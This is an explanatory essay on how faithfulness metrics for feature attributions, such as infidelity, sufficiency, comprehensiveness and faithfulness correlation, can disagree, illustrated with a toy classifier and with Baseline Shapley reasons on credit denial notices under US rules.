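Comprehensiveness and sufficiency consider only which words are on a list. Two other common scores grade the numbers in a feature attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity, which treats the attribution as a prediction of how the output will change:

infidelity = average of (I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

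Here x is the input, I is a change to it, φ is the attribution and f is the model's output. If the tester deletes one word at a time, the predicted fall in the output is that word's attribution. Lower infidelity is better.

The tester chooses which changes infidelity averages over, and Yeh and colleagues proved that this choice determines which attribution is best. The best attribution is the gradient for tiny changes to one input at a time, word omission for removing one whole input at a time, and Shapley values for removing random sets of inputs with certain weights. A developer who compares these methods by infidelity therefore partly determines the result by choosing the changes.

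*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines faithfulness correlation, which is less strict than infidelity. The tester replaces random sets of features, all of the same size, with neutral values and correlates each set's total attribution with the fall in the output. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but can greatly increase infidelity.

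### One text, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues call two scores rank-non-equivalent if they ever rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They use a function with four inputs to prove that this is true of every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The function's values, divided by 20, can serve as a classifier's probabilities for a four-word text.

| Words left in the text | Probability of the original answer |
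|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.85 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.90 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2 | 0.05 |
| 2, 3 | 0.35 |
| 3, 4 | 0.30 |
| 1, 4 | 0.25 |

Three attributions compete to explain the answer. The two words with the highest values form each keyword list, and infidelity here uses single-word deletions.

| Attribution for words 1 to 4 | Keywords | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
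|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1, 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Y: 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2, 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| Z: 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3, 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each attribution does best on one score. X perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any single word, but its two keywords are nearly useless on their own. Deleting Z's keywords has the largest effect, because words 1 and 2 depend on the others.

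Faithfulness correlation can also conflict with infidelity. Doubling X's values gives an infidelity of 0.099, worse than Z's. But for single deletions, the doubled version has a perfect correlation of 1, while Z's is −0.36.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree here only because each word's effect depends on the other words. If each word contributed a fixed amount, deleting a list would remove its words' contributions, and keeping only the list would remove the rest. The two drops in the model's output would always add up to the same total, so the list with the best comprehensiveness would also have the best sufficiency. Infidelity could still differ, because it depends on the numbers assigned to the words and not just on which words rank highest.

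### Describing a score in three parts

To show where such conflicts come from, Shanklin and colleagues describe each of eight scores, including these four, by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a distribution the tester specifies | The output changes by the predicted amount | Average |
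| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced, all the same size | The output falls more for sets with a larger total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the keywords | The probability falls | One comparison only |
| Sufficiency | The keywords alone | The probability stays high | One comparison only |

PGI, another of the eight, resembles comprehensiveness but counts a rise in the output as much as a fall. Naming "nap" in "Great movie for a great nap!" would therefore probably raise a list's PGI score, while it would lower the list's comprehensiveness score.

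Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores test different claims, and that an explanation doesn't specify which claim it makes. The keyword "repulsive" might mean that the classifier would have answered differently without the word, or that the word alone would have been enough to produce the same answer. One of these claims about the model's behaviour can be true while the other is false. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical assumptions one prefers.

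### The reasons on a credit notice

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on credit notices. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but the Bureau thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A notice also need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can just say "length of residence", which makes it very close to a keyword explanation.

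In 2022 the Bureau said that these duties apply fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the law and the official interpretation did not change.

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo propose a way to choose the reasons for a denial. They take a model that predicts the probability p that an applicant will default and work with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the total that logistic regression calculates before converting it to a probability. Their method, Baseline Shapley, works like SHAP but starts from a reference applicant whom the model would approve instead of the model's average output. It switches the factors one at a time to the rejected applicant's values and averages each factor's effect over all orders. The factors with the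 largest averages become the reasons.

Nair and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data in which a lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. One rejected applicant has a risk of 29.4%, and the reference applicant has a risk of 1.6%. The gap between them is 3.24 in log-odds. The age of the applicant's credit history accounts for 1.93 of that gap, and recent credit inquiries account for 1.01.

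The choice of reference matters a lot here. The 25% cut-off corresponds to log-odds of −1.10 and the applicant is at −0.88, so the application failed by only 0.22. The method explains the gap between the applicant and the reference, which is almost fifteen times as large. Fewer inquiries would probably have been enough for approval, but the method ranks credit age, which the applicant can't quickly change, first.

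Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference applicant close to the cut-off, which Nair and colleagues' method allows. They point out that the Bureau's first example of an acceptable method compares applicants with those who only just passed. But the Bureau's second example uses the average of all applicants, so the rules support their choice but don't require it.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (October 2026) makes the related point that contributions can add up exactly even when the reference is a poor choice. Contributions also don't always show what to put on the notice. If the method treats several facts about a credit card as one factor, a large contribution doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

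### Four factors and three possible notices

Factors that work together pose a harder problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only if both are present. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
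|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the applicant were 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting the utilisation figure alone would secure the loan, while correcting the missed payments alone would not. The notice would give an applicant whose utilisation had been misreported no reason to check it.

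Applying the deletion scores to this example produces yet another notice. Here "deleting" a factor means giving it the reference applicant's value.

| Rule for choosing two factors | Factors on the notice |
|---|---|
| Largest Baseline Shapley values | Missed payments and inquiries |
| Best sufficiency | Missed payments and inquiries |
| Best comprehensiveness | Missed payments and either short history or high utilisation |
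| Largest effect when corrected alone | Short history and high utilisation |

Comprehensiveness is highest for a mixed pair, made up of missed payments and one of the two interacting factors, because correcting either interacting factor removes their whole joint effect of 4. Correcting missed payments as well brings the total fall to 7, compared with 5.5 for missed payments and inquiries and 4 for both interacting factors.

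The best notice depends partly on its purpose. Shanklin and colleagues say the law is meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short. The second purpose favours listing factors that would make a large difference if corrected. Splitting joint effects could also undermine the first purpose, because if one of the interacting factors were a stand-in for race, halving the value assigned to it could keep it off the notice.

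Ranking factors by how much the score changes when each is corrected alone does not always work either. Suppose the model adds a penalty of 4 if either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method gives each factor a value of 0, while Baseline Shapley gives each a value of 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the law count against Baseline Shapley in some cases but don't supply a rule to replace it.

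They also prove that, for notices of a fixed length, choosing the largest Baseline Shapley values is the same as maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. A lender who chose a notice this way and then checked it with that version would always get the best possible result, so the check would not be an independent test.

### Different claims or poor measurements?

Two faithfulness scores can disagree because they measure different things or because one of them is inaccurate. Shanklin and colleagues think the first reason explains most disagreements. The credit example supports them, because the rules select different factors even though the example contains no randomness, unnatural text or estimation error. More accurate measurement therefore could not make the rules agree.

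Other researchers attribute more of the disagreement to faulty scores. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) compares scores with the real faithfulness of explanations for a model where that faithfulness is known. As quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, the study found some scores "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

A test by Barr and colleagues supports this view. They took correct explanations of a logistic regression model and shuffled a growing share of them among cases. A good score should get steadily worse as this share grows, because it is hard to think of a claim for which another case's explanation would be an improvement. Ablation did get steadily worse, but bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half the explanations were misplaced, and PGI did not worsen steadily.

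The formal argument of Shanklin and colleagues cannot rule out faulty measures. Rank non-equivalence requires only one reversal, and two slightly inaccurate measures of the same quantity would eventually produce one. The three-part description also fits scores that nobody should use. For example, an inverted comprehensiveness score, which rewards lists whose removal changes nothing, would still meet all the formal conditions. The description identifies what a score tests, but showing that this is worth testing requires a separate argument.

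Tests with known answers have the opposite limitation. In Barr and colleagues' logistic regression model, each feature adds a fixed amount, so everyone can agree on the correct attribution. In the credit example, however, 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 are correct shares of the gap, and 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 are correct effects of single corrections, so knowing exactly how the model works does not settle which set to use.

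I think each view is right about some of the conflicts. The disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency is mostly about claims, while PGI's failure on shuffled explanations is a measurement problem. Some cases are harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement for a missing feature belongs to the claim or to the measurement.

### What each view recommends

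If the scores are imperfect measurements of the same quantity, a developer should test them on cases with known answers, for example by measuring their diagnosticity, and discard those that fail. Averaging the remaining scores would then make sense, because their errors might cancel out. If the scores test different claims, their average has no clear meaning, just as the average of a hill's height above the sea and its height above the valley measures neither. In that case, the developer should write down what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader and choose a score that tests that.

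Researchers often choose scores for other reasons. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared explanations on 32 datasets. They picked two of the nine faithfulness scores in a software library because they considered them well suited to tables. One of the two was designed for images, so they converted each row of data into an image format. Suitability for tables is a sensible requirement, but it doesn't determine whether a user should care about deleting features or about keeping them.

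A lender should first decide what the notice will claim, because a precise measurement of the wrong claim would still produce the wrong notice. If the lender wants to show applicants what to correct, it could choose a reference close to the cut-off and measure the effect of correcting each factor alone. It should then test the calculation on a simple model with known effects, and check separately for penalties that remain after a single correction.

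Sometimes the lender can avoid the conflict by naming interacting factors together. Nair and colleagues already merge closely related measures, such as two counts of credit inquiries. If the lender treated short history and high utilisation as one factor, that factor would have a Baseline Shapley value of 4, the highest of the three. The notice would then list that combination first and missed payments second. This works for one obvious pair, but a model with many overlapping interactions would produce too many combinations to fit into four reasons.
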